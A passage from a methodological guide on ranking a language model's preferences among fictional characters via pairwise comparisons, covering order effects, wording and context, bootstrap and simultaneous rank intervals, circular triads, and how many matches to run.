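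Across 27 such sets of choices, the winner differed between the two presentation orders for 8% to 84% of items, with a median of 40%. But each item had only one match per order, so some of these differences must be sampling noise. With a win probability of 60% and no order effect, two matches would disagree 48% of the time. *JEV versus LLMs* repeats the identical prompt, which provides a baseline for this noise that the count above lacks.

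Researchers also have to decide how to score a pair of matches when the two presentation orders produce different winners. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) picks the winner at random in this case, which suits a tournament that needs a winner from every comparison. For a ranking, this gives the same average win share as counting the two matches separately, but with more noise. For two equal characters, the sampling variance doubles, and at q = 80% it triples.

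If the splits are discarded, the raw win percentage exaggerates the preference. If Holmes leads by 0.5 in log-odds, he wins 62% of his matches with no order effect, but 73% of the cases in which both orders agree, because requiring both orders to agree squares the odds. The order effect b cancels out of the 73% exactly, even if it differs from pair to pair, so half the log-odds of the agreed results is a fair estimate of the gap.

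A model can also treat positions equally on average and still make unstable choices. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, had models rank whole lists of films and books, with the same items in 20 different input orders. For one small Llama model and lists of 25 films, the average Kendall correlation between the rankings was 0.64. One correction method gave items in each input position a more equal chance of reaching the top five but lowered the correlation to 0.12. With averaging over three shuffled orders, it was 0.75. This evidence is indirect, because ranking a whole list differs from choosing between two characters.

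### Response format and task context

The reply format can matter as much as the question. In *Do LLMs Have Stable Preferences?*, Robert Gambee had GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 choose between pairs of tasks from a set of 12, which ranged from writing a poem to designing a deadly virus. In one format, the model answered freely and a second model identified its choice. In the other, the model had to return one of the two options in a fixed structure. Gambee fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each set of choices and set the rating of "Do nothing" to zero.

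Every task's rating had the same sign in both formats, meaning that the models placed the same tasks above and below doing nothing. The sizes of the ratings differed considerably, and for some tasks the confidence intervals didn't overlap. In the free format, both models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks, which left fewer results for those tasks and wider intervals. Gambee suggests that free answers also give a model more room to reason. The format may also have changed the appeal of "Do nothing", which would shift all the other ratings at once. For a study of characters, it is safest to use one format throughout and report it, perhaps checking some of the pairs in a second format.

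Placing the same question inside a task is a larger change. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between countries while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no task. They used 15 countries and six questions, such as which country has "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. Each model compared every pair 20 times in each order, for every question and context, which took 126,000 prompts per model.

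They then tested whether any two contexts produced different choices for each model and question. The difference was significant in 37% of 300 comparisons, ranging from 15 of 60 for the smallest Llama model to 33 of 60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They also tried paraphrases and other temperatures on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What changed (Llama 3.3 70B) | Significant differences | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
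| Context | 22 of 60 | 3 |
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 | 1.5 |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 | 7.5 |

The results for paraphrase and temperature are close to what chance would produce. This agrees with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that rephrasing changes little, but seems to conflict with Blumer and colleagues' findings. The two experiments used different models and items, and some of the 50 wordings were hardly paraphrases. Wording effects are probably small for careful paraphrases and large when the new wording shifts the question's meaning, and a researcher may not notice such a shift in advance.

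A statistically significant shift can be small. In a second experiment, the five models compared 50 outcomes, such as saving a life, receiving money or preventing their own shutdown. The rank correlation between contexts averaged 0.96, but 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and the average shift was 2.5 places out of 50. A ranking of characters would probably also be stable at the top and bottom and less stable in the middle. Its correlation between contexts may be lower, because the 0.96 is partly due to extreme outcomes such as nuclear war. Among the outcomes about human life alone, the correlation between the two least similar contexts averaged 0.71.

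Preference studies usually ask the bare question with no task. Its rankings differed from those in other contexts more than any except the Reddit post's did, so it isn't a neutral average of the others. Averaging over careful paraphrases makes sense because they are interchangeable ways of asking the same question. An average over contexts, however, depends on how many news articles and Reddit posts the researcher included, so separate rankings are more informative unless the intended use determines the mix of contexts.

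### Average win probability and average utility

Using each wording or context only once has a hidden drawback if the researcher wants to know how strongly the model prefers a character, rather than just how often it picks that character. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies this problem for leaderboards of language models, where each user and task forms a separate context. Within a context, choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the gap between two options reflects the difference in their utility, a number for how good each option is. The aim is to rank the options by their average utility over all contexts.

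Suppose a model compares Holmes and Ahab in three equally common contexts. The gaps are invented.

| Context | Holmes's lead in log-odds | Holmes's win probability |
|---|---|---|
| Solving a theft | +4.0 | 98% |
| Crewing a ship | −1.5 | 18% |
| Telling sea stories | −1.5 | 18% |
| Average | +0.33 | 45% |

Holmes has the higher average utility, but Ahab wins more matches. The win probability can't exceed 100%, so a very large lead in one context raises it only slightly more than a fairly large lead does.

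A researcher who runs one match in each context learns only the 45%, however many contexts they sample. The figure would be the same if Ahab led by 0.2 in every context, and he would then have the higher average utility too. Two matches per context are enough to tell the two cases apart, because both matches go to the same character 79% of the time in the table's case and only 51% of the time if Ahab always leads by 0.2.

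More complicated mixtures need more repeats. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number required in each context grows as log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between two options, and that no method can do fundamentally better. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that the researcher knows β, which sets how strongly a difference in utility affects the choice. At β = 1, the largest possible difference gives a win probability of only 73%. Under a condition in their proof, 21 repeats are then sufficient for a Δ of 0.1, and 23 for 0.05. At β = 4, where the largest difference gives 98%, the same condition gives 425 and 463 repeats for the same values of Δ. These numbers are enough even in the worst case, so a typical study should need fewer.

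The obvious method does much worse. It estimates the gap in each context from the recorded wins, cuts off any estimate beyond the permitted range, and averages the results. The cut-off biases the estimates, and the required number of repeats grows as 1/Δ². One of Aiyer and Shao's remedies replaces the log-odds after w wins in d matches with

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/w) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − w))

and divides by β. A 3–1 result then counts as 0.83 instead of 1.10, and a 4–0 result as 2.08 instead of infinity. The remaining bias shrinks exponentially as d grows. Another remedy draws the number of repeats at random for each context, so that most contexts get very few and a handful get many. In one set of simulations it used between 1 and 2.24 matches per context on average. Repeats don't replace contexts, however. The number of contexts in their guarantees still grows at least as fast as 1/Δ².

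Researchers studying characters usually want to know which character the model would pick more often across reasonable wordings. One match per wording can answer that, because the question is about average win probability. A Bradley–Terry fit to a full round robin ranks the characters by average win probability, but its strengths are not average utilities. In the example above, the pooled fit would put Ahab ahead by 0.2, although Holmes's average utility is 0.33 higher. A researcher who wants to claim that the model values one character more intensely than another needs repeats within each wording or context.

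For the usual question, each of a pair's ten matches could use a different wording. Under each wording, every character would appear first in nine or ten of its 19 matches, so an order effect that varies with the wording would have little influence on any character's total. Five of the wordings would reverse the presentation orders used in the other five, so every pair would have five matches in each order.

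## Testing whether an ordering is stable

Suppose the study of 20 characters has been run five times with new seeds, using ten wordings and ten matches per pair. The quickest tests compare the five final rankings. The others use the matches from a single run, so they also work for a study that nobody has repeated.

### Rank correlation between reruns

Kendall's τ compares two lists pair by pair:

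τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Spearman's ρ uses d, the number of places each character moves between the lists:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose one run ranks five characters as Bennet, Holmes, Ahab, Dracula, Scrooge, and the next as Holmes, Bennet, Ahab, Scrooge, Dracula. Two of the ten pairs have changed order, so Kendall's τ is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Four characters have moved one place each, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A report has to name the measure it uses because ρ is usually higher than τ. Sato's reruns with five columns averaged 0.854 for τ and 0.916 for ρ. τ is easier to interpret, because two runs put a randomly chosen pair in the same order with probability (1 + τ)/2, which is 95% at τ = 0.9.

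In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, Jee and Shaw (2026) had eight models choose between two films at a time from a set of 200, in five runs of 4,000 matches. They decided in advance to accept a model's ranking if the average ρ between runs was more than 0.80. That is a loose standard for a list of 200, because at ρ = 0.80 a film typically moves about 37 places between runs. They set the temperature to 0, so their reruns mainly test the effect of new pairs and presentation orders.

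Two runs can rank 20 characters with a correlation of about 0.95 and still disagree about which comes first. If the second run drops the leader to sixth and keeps the other 19 in order, only five of the 190 pairs change, and Kendall's τ is 0.947. If it instead reverses the first six and leaves the other 14 in place, Spearman's ρ is 0.947. Both measures stay high because they cover the whole list, and most pairs in a list of 20 are far enough apart to be easy to order.

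Ordinary sampling noise has the same effect. In the cast whose neighbours are 0.2 log-odds apart, two reruns at m = 10 would have a τ of about 0.91 and a ρ of about 0.98. By a rough calculation, the same character would rank first in both reruns less than 60% of the time.

### Overlap of the top k

A researcher who cares only about the top of the list can count how many characters appear in the top k of both runs and divide by k. If the first six characters appear in reverse order in the second run, the two top fives share four names, an overlap of 80%, but the overlap for k = 1 is zero. Two random orders of 20 characters share a quarter of their top five on average, so an overlap of 40% is only a little better than chance.

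The measure ignores order within the top k, and when k is 5, a fall from fifth to sixth changes it as much as a fall from fifth to twentieth. It's best to report it for several values of k, along with the number of runs in which each leading character came first.

### Split-half reliability

Without reruns, a researcher can divide the matches of one study into two random halves, rank the characters in each, and correlate the results. Each half has only half the data, so the correlation r understates the stability of the full study. The Spearman–Brown correction estimates the correlation between two studies of full size:

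reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

If two halves with five matches per pair correlate at 0.80, the Spearman-Brown formula gives an estimated reliability of 1.6/1.8, or 0.89, for all ten matches. The formula is meant for scores such as strengths and is only approximate for rank correlations, as *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) notes. Because a single split can produce a high correlation by chance, that study averaged over 1,000 random splits of its human respondents.

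How the researcher splits the data determines what the result covers. If both halves contain all ten wordings, the reliability does not measure how much the ordering would change with new wordings. Putting five wordings in each half makes the reliability reflect differences between wordings. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of people's preferences about advertising in chatbot replies, similarly splits its data by source instance rather than by individual judgement.

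Studies in which human assessors compare pieces of work often report a related figure, scale separation reliability:

1 − (average squared standard error) / (variance of the fitted strengths)

*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) describes research that found it very close to split-half reliability. But *Parameter estimation in Comparative Judgement* (2024) reports that Bramley found in 2015 simulations that it can be too high when the program chooses pairs based on earlier results. Jee and Shaw also chose pairs this way, and they cite the agreement between their runs as evidence that doing so did no harm. That is a fair argument, because each run started afresh and chance affected each one separately.

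All these coefficients rise when the cast is more varied. With neighbours 0.2 apart and m = 10, scale separation reliability is about 0.98, even though about four of the 19 neighbouring pairs are in the wrong order. Adding a few characters that the model strongly dislikes would raise the reliability further without helping to order any of those pairs.

### Bootstrap ranks and the probability that one character ranks above another

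The bootstrap can also show which ranks are uncertain, if the program records every character's rank in each resample. A character's rank interval is the middle 95% of its ranks. *SWE-Duel* (2026) did this with 1,000 resamples for a tournament of 11 coding agents. The leader's interval ran from 1 to 5, six agents had intervals that included first place, and no two adjacent agents could be told apart at the 95% level.

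The same resamples give the probability that Holmes ranks above Ahab, which is the share of resamples in which he does. For a round robin it is close to

Φ(fitted gap / standard error of the gap)

where Φ is the area under the bell curve to the left of a value. Holmes's 100 wins to Ahab's 94 at m = 10 put him 0.6 standard errors ahead, so the probability is Φ(0.6), or 73%. This is different from the win probability, which at the fitted gap of 0.12 is only 53%. If the gap stayed at 0.12 with 150 matches per pair, the probability that Holmes ranks higher would be 99%, and he would still win only 53% of the matches.

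The researcher should estimate a character's probability of ranking first from the share of resamples in which that character comes first, because pairwise probabilities don't determine it. If Bennet has an 80% chance of ranking above each of four rivals, her chance of ranking above all four could be anywhere from 20% to 80%.

Bootstrap ranks are overconfident when characters are tied or nearly tied. The bootstrap adds new noise around the observed gap as if that were the true gap. If Holmes and Ahab are equal, the bootstrap probability that Holmes ranks higher should be 50%, but it is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 100%. In one study in ten it will be above 95% or below 5%. More matches don't help, because the observed gap and its standard error shrink together. If all 20 characters were equal, the one that happened to finish first would get a rank interval of roughly 1 to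 11, even though every place from 1 to 20 is arbitrary.

Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, proved that the ordinary bootstrap fails in this way. They propose drawing resamples much smaller than the original data, which makes the method treat close characters as tied. This gives the right answer for exact ties as the data grow, but it can still fail for near-ties, and the researcher has to choose the resample size.

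### From intervals to tiers

A character's rank depends on the gaps between its strength and the strengths of all the others. Many rankings include an interval for each character's strength, and readers look for overlaps, but this isn't a good test of the order. The width of each interval also depends on where the scale's zero is. If the program fixes Holmes at zero, his interval has no width.

At m = 10, with 20 characters of similar strength, each estimated strength has a standard error of about 0.14, so two 95% intervals stop overlapping when the gap reaches 0.54. A gap of 0.39 would be significant for one pair chosen in advance. But 0.54 is too low a threshold for comparing all 190 pairs at once, because even if all the characters were equally strong, roughly four studies in ten would contain a pair whose intervals didn't overlap.

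Simultaneous intervals solve this by covering all the gaps together. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, describe a program that builds them in four steps:

1. Estimate the strengths and the covariances of their errors.
2. Simulate many sets of errors, and record the largest error in any gap each time, measured in standard errors.
3. Take the value c that this largest error stays below in 95% of the simulations.
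4. Call one character better than another only if the gap between them exceeds c standard errors.

For 20 characters of similar strength, c is about 3.5. At m = 10, one character must therefore lead another by about 0.71 log-odds, or 35 wins, before the data settle their order. Each character's rank interval then follows by counting:

best possible rank = 1 + (number of characters shown to be better)

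worst possible rank = n − (number of characters shown to be worse)

With 95% confidence, all 20 intervals are correct at the same time. If the fitted strengths were exactly 0.2 apart, the intervals would be about as follows.

| Character | m = 10 | m = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 to 5 | 1 to 3 |
| Second | 1 to 6 | 1 to 4 |
| Tenth | 6 to 14 | 9 to 11 |

A character is certain to be in the top k if its worst possible rank is k or better, and certain to be outside if its best possible rank is worse than k. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses this rule for language models. At m = 10, only the leader of this cast is certain to be in the top five. Characters in tenth place and below are certain to be outside, and the other eight are undecided. A researcher who chose one character before seeing the data needs only the 19 gaps between that character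 and the others, which lowers c to about 2.9.

A tier is a group of characters whose order can't be determined from the data, but the boundaries between tiers are partly a choice. In the evenly spaced cast, the data are enough to separate first from ninth, but not first from fifth or fifth from ninth. One workable rule is to start a new tier at the first character shown to be worse than the current tier's leader. The data may still be insufficient to rank characters on either side of such a boundary, so the rank intervals should appear next to the tiers.

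*Chatbot Arena* (2024), which describes a public leaderboard based on human votes, ranks each model at one plus the number of models whose entire confidence interval lies above its own, so several models can share first place. This rank is only the best in the range of ranks a model could plausibly hold, and a model with few votes can rank high because its confidence interval is wide.

With enough matches, even trivial differences become statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, suggest testing whether a difference exceeds a margin chosen in advance. For characters, the margin might be 0.1, which corresponds to a win probability of 52.5%.

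### What to resample

All these intervals depend on what the program treats as an independent unit. Resampling single matches estimates how much the ranking would change if the same prompts were run again. It doesn't estimate how much the ranking would change with different wordings, because each resample contains nearly the same mix of wordings as the original data.

In the earlier example, each wording typically shifts the gap between Holmes and Ahab by 0.6 log-odds. With ten wordings, the true standard error and the bootstrap's estimate of it are as follows.

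| Matches per pair | True standard error | Standard error from resampling matches | How often a "95%" interval contains the true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 83% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 16% |

More matches make the intervals less reliable, because the intervals narrow around a value that still depends on ten wordings. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found a similar problem in real benchmarks, where standard errors became up to three times as large after an adjustment for related questions.

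To include variation between wordings, the program should resample whole wordings, each with all its matches. This method, the cluster bootstrap, is known to underestimate errors when there are few groups (here, wordings), as *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out. By calculation, an interval from ten wordings should be about 20% wider than the bootstrap makes it, and one from four wordings nearly twice as wide.

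Resampling whole pairs, with all their matches, tests whether the ranking depends on a few odd matchups. This test is most useful when the study sampled only some of the pairs. Each resample leaves out about 37% of the pairs, so in a sparse design the program must check that the remaining pairs still connect all the characters.

Neuhof and Benjamini compared such choices on a test of general knowledge, with 15 models, 57 subjects and 100 versions of the prompt. When they treated each answer as a separate unit, the models were clearly distinguishable, and using prompt versions as the units gave almost the same clear order. When they used subjects as the units, the rank intervals overlapped, and three models could have ranked fourth. The three analyses differed only in their estimated errors, not in their averages. For that test, new subjects would change the ranking more than new prompts would.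 A study of characters might find the opposite, so it should compare the intervals from resampling matches with those from resampling wordings.

### Removing the most influential matches

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal changes which model ranks first. In one collection of 57,477 human votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two votes made two versions of GPT-4 swap places at the top, and removing three changed which models were in the top five.

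| Collection | Who judged | Removals that change first place | Share of all matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

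Testing the removal of every possible set of votes would take far too long. Instead, the method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the votes that contribute most, and refits the Bradley–Terry model to check that the order changes. Any reversal it reports is therefore certain, but it may miss some.

The two decisive votes were losses by one of the GPT-4 versions to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have the most influence because the fit gives losses to weak opponents a very low probability. Removing a loss to an equal opponent raises a model's strength only about half as much as removing an upset.

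This check differs from a test of sampling error because it removes the worst possible matches instead of random ones. Removing two random votes from 57,477 would change almost nothing. The two also respond differently to more data. In a round robin of n similar characters, the share of matches that must go to close a gap is roughly

gap / (2(n − 1))

and m does not appear in it. When Holmes leads Ahab by 100 wins to 94 at m = 10, removing six of his direct wins over Ahab brings them level, and a seventh removal puts Ahab ahead. That is seven of 1,900 matches, or about 0.4%. At m = 1,000, the same gap of 0.12 would be six standard errors, so a rerun would almost never reverse it, yet removing about 0.35% of the matches still would.

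A small number of removals therefore shows that the gap is small or that a few odd results created it, not that the order would change in a rerun. For characters, the most useful output is the list of influential matches. The researcher should read the replies in those matches and check for parsing errors, refusals that the script counted as choices, or a single wording that supplied most of the influential matches. If nothing is wrong with an influential match, it should stay in the data.

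### Circular triads

The tests so far assume that there is a single order to find. A circular triad is a cycle of three characters, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. To count them, the researcher names a winner for each pair by majority, breaking ties at random, and lets w_i be the number of opponents that character i beats. The number of circular triads is

T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ w_i(w_i − 1)/2

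With five characters who beat 4, 2, 2, 2 and 0 opponents, T is 10 − 9 = 1. Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistency, from 1940, compares this with the largest possible number:

ζ = 1 − T / T_max

T_max is n(n² − 1)/24 for odd n and n(n² − 4)/24 for even n. For five characters it is 5, so ζ is 0.8. For 20 characters it is 330, out of 1,140 possible triads. Random choices would produce 285 circular triads on average, giving a ζ of about 0.14 instead of zero.

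Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, applied this to three small models (7 or 8 billion parameters) from the Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen families. The models judged which of two households seeking homeless services was more vulnerable, or which of two emergency patients should be seen first. They used three sets of 325 to 698 households and one set of 500 patients. Each run sampled 40% of the pairs.

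If Bradley–Terry holds and neighbours are always the same distance apart, circular triads arise almost only among characters that are close in rank. Their number then grows in proportion to n, while the number of possible triads grows as n³, so the circular share should shrink as 1/n². Pokharel and colleagues found that it stayed about the same as n grew. In the results they report in full, ζ ranged from 0.79 to 0.93, so about 2% to 5% of triads were circular. They conclude that the models' errors don't follow Bradley–Terry.

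The evidence doesn't establish that conclusion. The different values of n came from random subsets of the same households and patients, and a random subset has the same expected share of circular triads as the full set, whatever process produced the choices. The 1/n² rule applies only if the range of strengths widens as items are added, which doesn't happen with random subsets. A constant share is therefore also compatible with Bradley–Terry.

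For families seeking housing, Qwen had the lowest consistency (ζ = 0.79) but the highest agreement between runs (τ = 0.93). Llama had a ζ of 0.87 and a τ of 0.88. Neither measure can replace the other, because a model that repeats the same cycles in every run gives a stable list that misrepresents many of its choices.

### Cycles from noise and cycles that persist

Pokharel and colleagues suggest computing ζ on a small round robin first, and argue that more data will not help if it is low. This holds only for cycles in the win probabilities themselves. Sampling noise also creates cycles, and these disappear as matches are added. In the cast with neighbours 0.2 apart, where Bradley–Terry holds exactly, the expected numbers are about as follows.

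| Matches per pair | Circular triads out of 1,140 | ζ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 138 | 0.58 |
| 11 | 21 | 0.94 |
| 51 | 3 | 0.99 |
| 101 | 1 | above 0.99 |

If the number of cycles levels off well above such a curve, some of the cycles are real. Jee and Shaw use a version of this comparison that needs only one data set. They compare the observed share of cycles with the shares in two simulations that keep the same pairs and match counts. One simulation decides matches by coin flip, and the other uses win probabilities from the fitted Bradley–Terry strengths. An observed share above nearly all the Bradley–Terry simulations suggests that a single scale doesn't fit. A slight excess is weak evidence, because noise spreads the fitted strengths too far apart, which produces too few cycles in the simulations.

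To test a particular cycle, the researcher should play new matches between its three characters and count only those, since the old matches are the reason for suspecting a cycle. Twelve new matches per pair, six in each presentation order, take 36 queries. The cycle reappears if each character wins at least seven of its twelve matches against the next. This happens 6% of the time if the three characters are equally strong, and 85% of the time if each has a 75% chance of winning any match against the next.

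A cycle that persists may still come from combining wordings. Suppose one wording ranks three characters A > B > C, another B > C > A, and a third C > A > B. Each wording gives a consistent order, but combining them produces a cycle, because A beats B under two of the three wordings, B beats C under two, and C beats A under two. Repeating the count within each wording would test for this. If the cycles disappear there, separate rankings for each wording will describe the model's choices better than one combined list.

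## Setting the number of matches and deciding when to stop

The tests so far apply to a ranking after the researcher has paid for the queries. The researcher can also use the same standard errors to choose the size of a study in advance, after deciding what the ranking must establish.

### The claim and the smallest gap that matters

For the 20 characters, the claim might be any of these four:

1. Holmes ranks above Ahab.
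2. The five characters at the top of the list are the five strongest.
3. The character in first place is the strongest.
4. All 20 characters are in the right order.

The researcher should write down the claim before seeing any results. If early matches put Dracula second by chance, a claim based on them will look better supported than it is, and the researcher can't use the same matches to test it.

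Testing the claim also requires setting the smallest gap that matters, which here is 0.2 log-odds, or a win probability of 55%. Characters closer than that count as tied. If the characters on either side of the claim are exactly 0.2 log-odds apart, the study should get the claim wrong at most 5% of the time.

### What the pilot measures

The pilot runs every pair once under each of ten wordings, with the presentation orders balanced, which makes ten matches per pair and 1,900 queries in total. It provides estimates of the spread of the strengths and the variation between wordings.

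To estimate the spread of the true strengths, the researcher subtracts the average squared standard error from the variance of the fitted strengths, because noise adds a little to that variance. If the variance is 1.36 and the average squared standard error is 0.03, the remaining variance is 1.33, which gives a standard deviation of 1.15. With that standard deviation, 20 evenly spaced characters would each be 0.2 from the next.

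To estimate the effect of wording, the researcher compares each character's win rates under the ten wordings. Each rate comes from 19 matches, so random variation in the answers alone would give a standard deviation of about 9.2 percentage points. Suppose the observed standard deviation, averaged over all the characters, is 9.8 points. The excess variance is 9.8² − 9.2², or a standard deviation of 3.4 points. Dividing by the average p(1 − p) of 0.16 converts this to 0.21 log-odds for one character, and multiplying by √2 gives 0.3 for the gap between two. This is half the shift assumed in the earlier example of Holmes and Ahab.

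The estimate of the spread is reliable, but with ten wordings and 20 characters, the true value behind the 0.3 could be anywhere from zero to about 0.5.

### Four budgets

Ordering two characters 0.2 apart correctly 95% of the time requires the standard error of their gap to be at most 0.2/1.645, or 0.12. Twenty wordings with a standard deviation of 0.3 contribute a standard error of 0.067, however many matches the researcher runs. The remaining error can come from sampling answers, and the standard-error formula for unequal strengths gives the number of matches needed to stay within that limit. The table rounds each result so that every wording gets the same number of matches.

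| Claim | Who plays | Wordings | Matches per pair | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holmes above Ahab | Only these two | 20 | 400 | 400 |
| Top five | All 190 pairs | 20 | 60 | 11,400 |
| First place | All 190 pairs | 20 | 80 | 15,200 |
| Full order | All 190 pairs | 50 | 200 | 38,000 |

Testing the claim about Holmes and Ahab takes few queries because it doesn't require matches with the other 18 characters. Comparing the two through a shared opponent takes two queries and gives half as much information about the pair as one direct match, so a direct match gives four times as much information per query. However, direct matches measure something slightly different from a full ranking. If the model's choices don't fit a single scale, Ahab could win most of his matches against Holmes and still rank below him.

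Determining first place takes more matches than determining the top five because more of the leader's matches are lopsided. Determining the full order takes more wordings as well as more matches, because with only 20 wordings it would take about 1,000 matches per pair.

Adding more wordings is also the best protection against an inaccurate pilot. If the standard deviation between wordings is actually 0.5, the top five would need about 260 matches per pair with 20 wordings, but only about 70 with 40 wordings.

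### Simulating the study

These budgets assume evenly spaced strengths, which no real cast has. A simulation can drop that assumption without using any queries:

1. Draw 20 true strengths from a bell curve with the pilot's standard deviation of 1.15.
2. Give each character a random shift under each wording, with a standard deviation of 0.21.
3. Generate the planned matches, including any order effect the pilot found.
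4. Fit the strengths and check whether the claim is right.
5. Repeat 1,000 times and count.

With 1,000 repeats, a success rate of 95% has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points.

A rough calculation suggests that, in such a simulation, the budgets in the table would give the wrong first place in a little under 10% of studies, the wrong top five in roughly 20%, and a fully correct order in only about 10%. The gap between first and second averages about 0.5 in casts drawn this way, so the leader is usually easy to identify. The gap between fifth and sixth averages only 0.18 and is below 0.05 in a quarter of casts.

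Most of the mistakes in the top five are swaps between characters that the researcher has already agreed to call tied. The chance that the study leaves out a character at least 0.2 stronger than one it includes is no more than about 2%. The claim should therefore say "the top five, apart from characters within 0.2 of the cut-off". A similar exception would not fix a claim about the full order, because most lists of 20 contain several near-ties. A researcher who sees this in the simulation can save 38,000 queries by making a smaller claim.

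### What to report when the order stays open

Getting the top five right 95% of the time is a lower standard than proving they are right. Suppose the study runs with 60 matches per pair and the fitted strengths come out exactly 0.2 apart. Simultaneous intervals require a lead of about 3.5 standard errors, here 0.40 to 0.46, to settle the order of two characters. The first three characters then clearly belong in the top five, and those from eighth place down clearly do not. The report should say that four characters are competing for the last two places.

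To have a 90% chance of showing that fifth is above sixth, the study would need a standard error of about 0.042. More matches alone can't achieve this with 20 wordings, because the wordings contribute 0.067 on their own. Even with 100 wordings, it would take nearly 700 matches per pair, or about 131,000 queries. Reporting the four characters as one tier is accurate and requires no more queries.

### Rules of thumb from classrooms and animal groups

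Education researchers have long faced the same planning problem in comparative judgement, where assessors see two pieces of student work at a time and pick the better one, and a Bradley–Terry fit turns their choices into marks. Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues (2019) combined 49 such assessments in *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* and found that each piece needs 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70, and 26 to 37 for 0.90. Reliability was more likely to reach a plateau with expert or peer assessors than with novices, and beyond that plateau many more comparisons raised it only slightly.

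Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalysed the original choices from 101 judging sessions. They recommend collecting at least ten times as many comparisons as there are items. At that minimum, each item appears about 20 times rather than ten, because every comparison involves two items. They aim for a scale separation reliability of 0.8, because at that level a second group of judges would very probably produce scores that correlate above 0.7 with the first group's.

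*On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment* (Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma, 2021) recommends more comparisons, 41 per item, for an accurate estimate of reliability. The recommendation is based on simulations, where the true reliability is known.

Biologists who rank animals by their fights and displays have a similar rule. In *A practical guide for inferring reliable dominance hierarchies and estimating their uncertainty*, Sánchez-Tójar, Schroeder and Farine (2018) tested five ranking methods on simulated groups that varied in steepness, which is how strongly a difference in rank affects the chance of winning. They suggest at least ten recorded interactions per individual for steep hierarchies, and ideally 20. They divide total interactions by the number of animals, and each interaction involves two animals, so each animal takes part in 20 to 40 on average.

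Converted to the study of 20 characters, all these rules are very lenient.

| Source | Aim | Total matches | Matches per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verhavert and colleagues | Reliability of 0.70 | 100 to 140 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Verhavert and colleagues | Reliability of 0.90 | 260 to 370 | 1.4 to 1.9 |
| Kinnear and colleagues | Reliability of 0.80 | 200 | 1.1 |
| Crompvoets and colleagues | Accurate reliability estimate | 410 | 2.2 |
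| Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues | Reliable hierarchy | 200 to 400 | 1.1 to 2.1 |

The invented cast agrees surprisingly well with the reliability figures. Its calculated scale separation reliability is about 0.82 with one match per pair and 0.90 with two. But even with two matches per pair, about seven of the 19 neighbouring pairs would be in the wrong order. That is unacceptable for a researcher who publishes a numbered list, but acceptable for a teacher who wants fair marks, because two essays of nearly equal quality get nearly equal marks whichever comes first.

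The rules are also rough averages, since the number of comparisons per item explained only 28% of the variation in reliability across the 64 sessions that did not choose pairs adaptively. About three quarters of the sessions came from education, where items may differ from one another more than characters in a cast do. Fitted scores in such studies typically have a standard deviation between 1.5 and 3.5, compared with about 1.2 in the pilot, and a narrower spread requires more matches for the same reliability.

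A reliability estimate from 20 people's comparisons can include disagreement between the judges. In some sessions that Kinnear and colleagues reanalysed, members of the public compared cold-brew coffees, ice creams and pizzas, and reliability stayed below 0.8 even with more than 100 comparisons per item, perhaps because people's tastes in food differ. By contrast, 20 runs of one prompt sample only one model's answer to one question. Varying the prompt's wording is the closest equivalent to a panel of judges, although answers probably vary less between wordings than between people.

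There are two reasons to expect cleaner data from a model than from animals. A model starts every conversation afresh, whereas one fight between animals can change the chances in the next. The researcher also sets the model's schedule, while an observer of animals has to take whichever encounters happen. The figures in the guidelines are low partly because animal interactions take so long to collect. An hour in the field may yield only a handful, while a thousand short queries to a model often cost little.

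### Why stopping when the order looks right misleads

A researcher who watches the results and chooses when to stop is more likely to mistake luck for a real difference. Suppose Holmes and Ahab are equally strong and the researcher expects Holmes to lead. Holmes will be ahead after ten matches 38% of the time. If the researcher instead checks after every match and stops as soon as Holmes leads, the chance that Holmes finishes ahead within ten matches rises to 75%.

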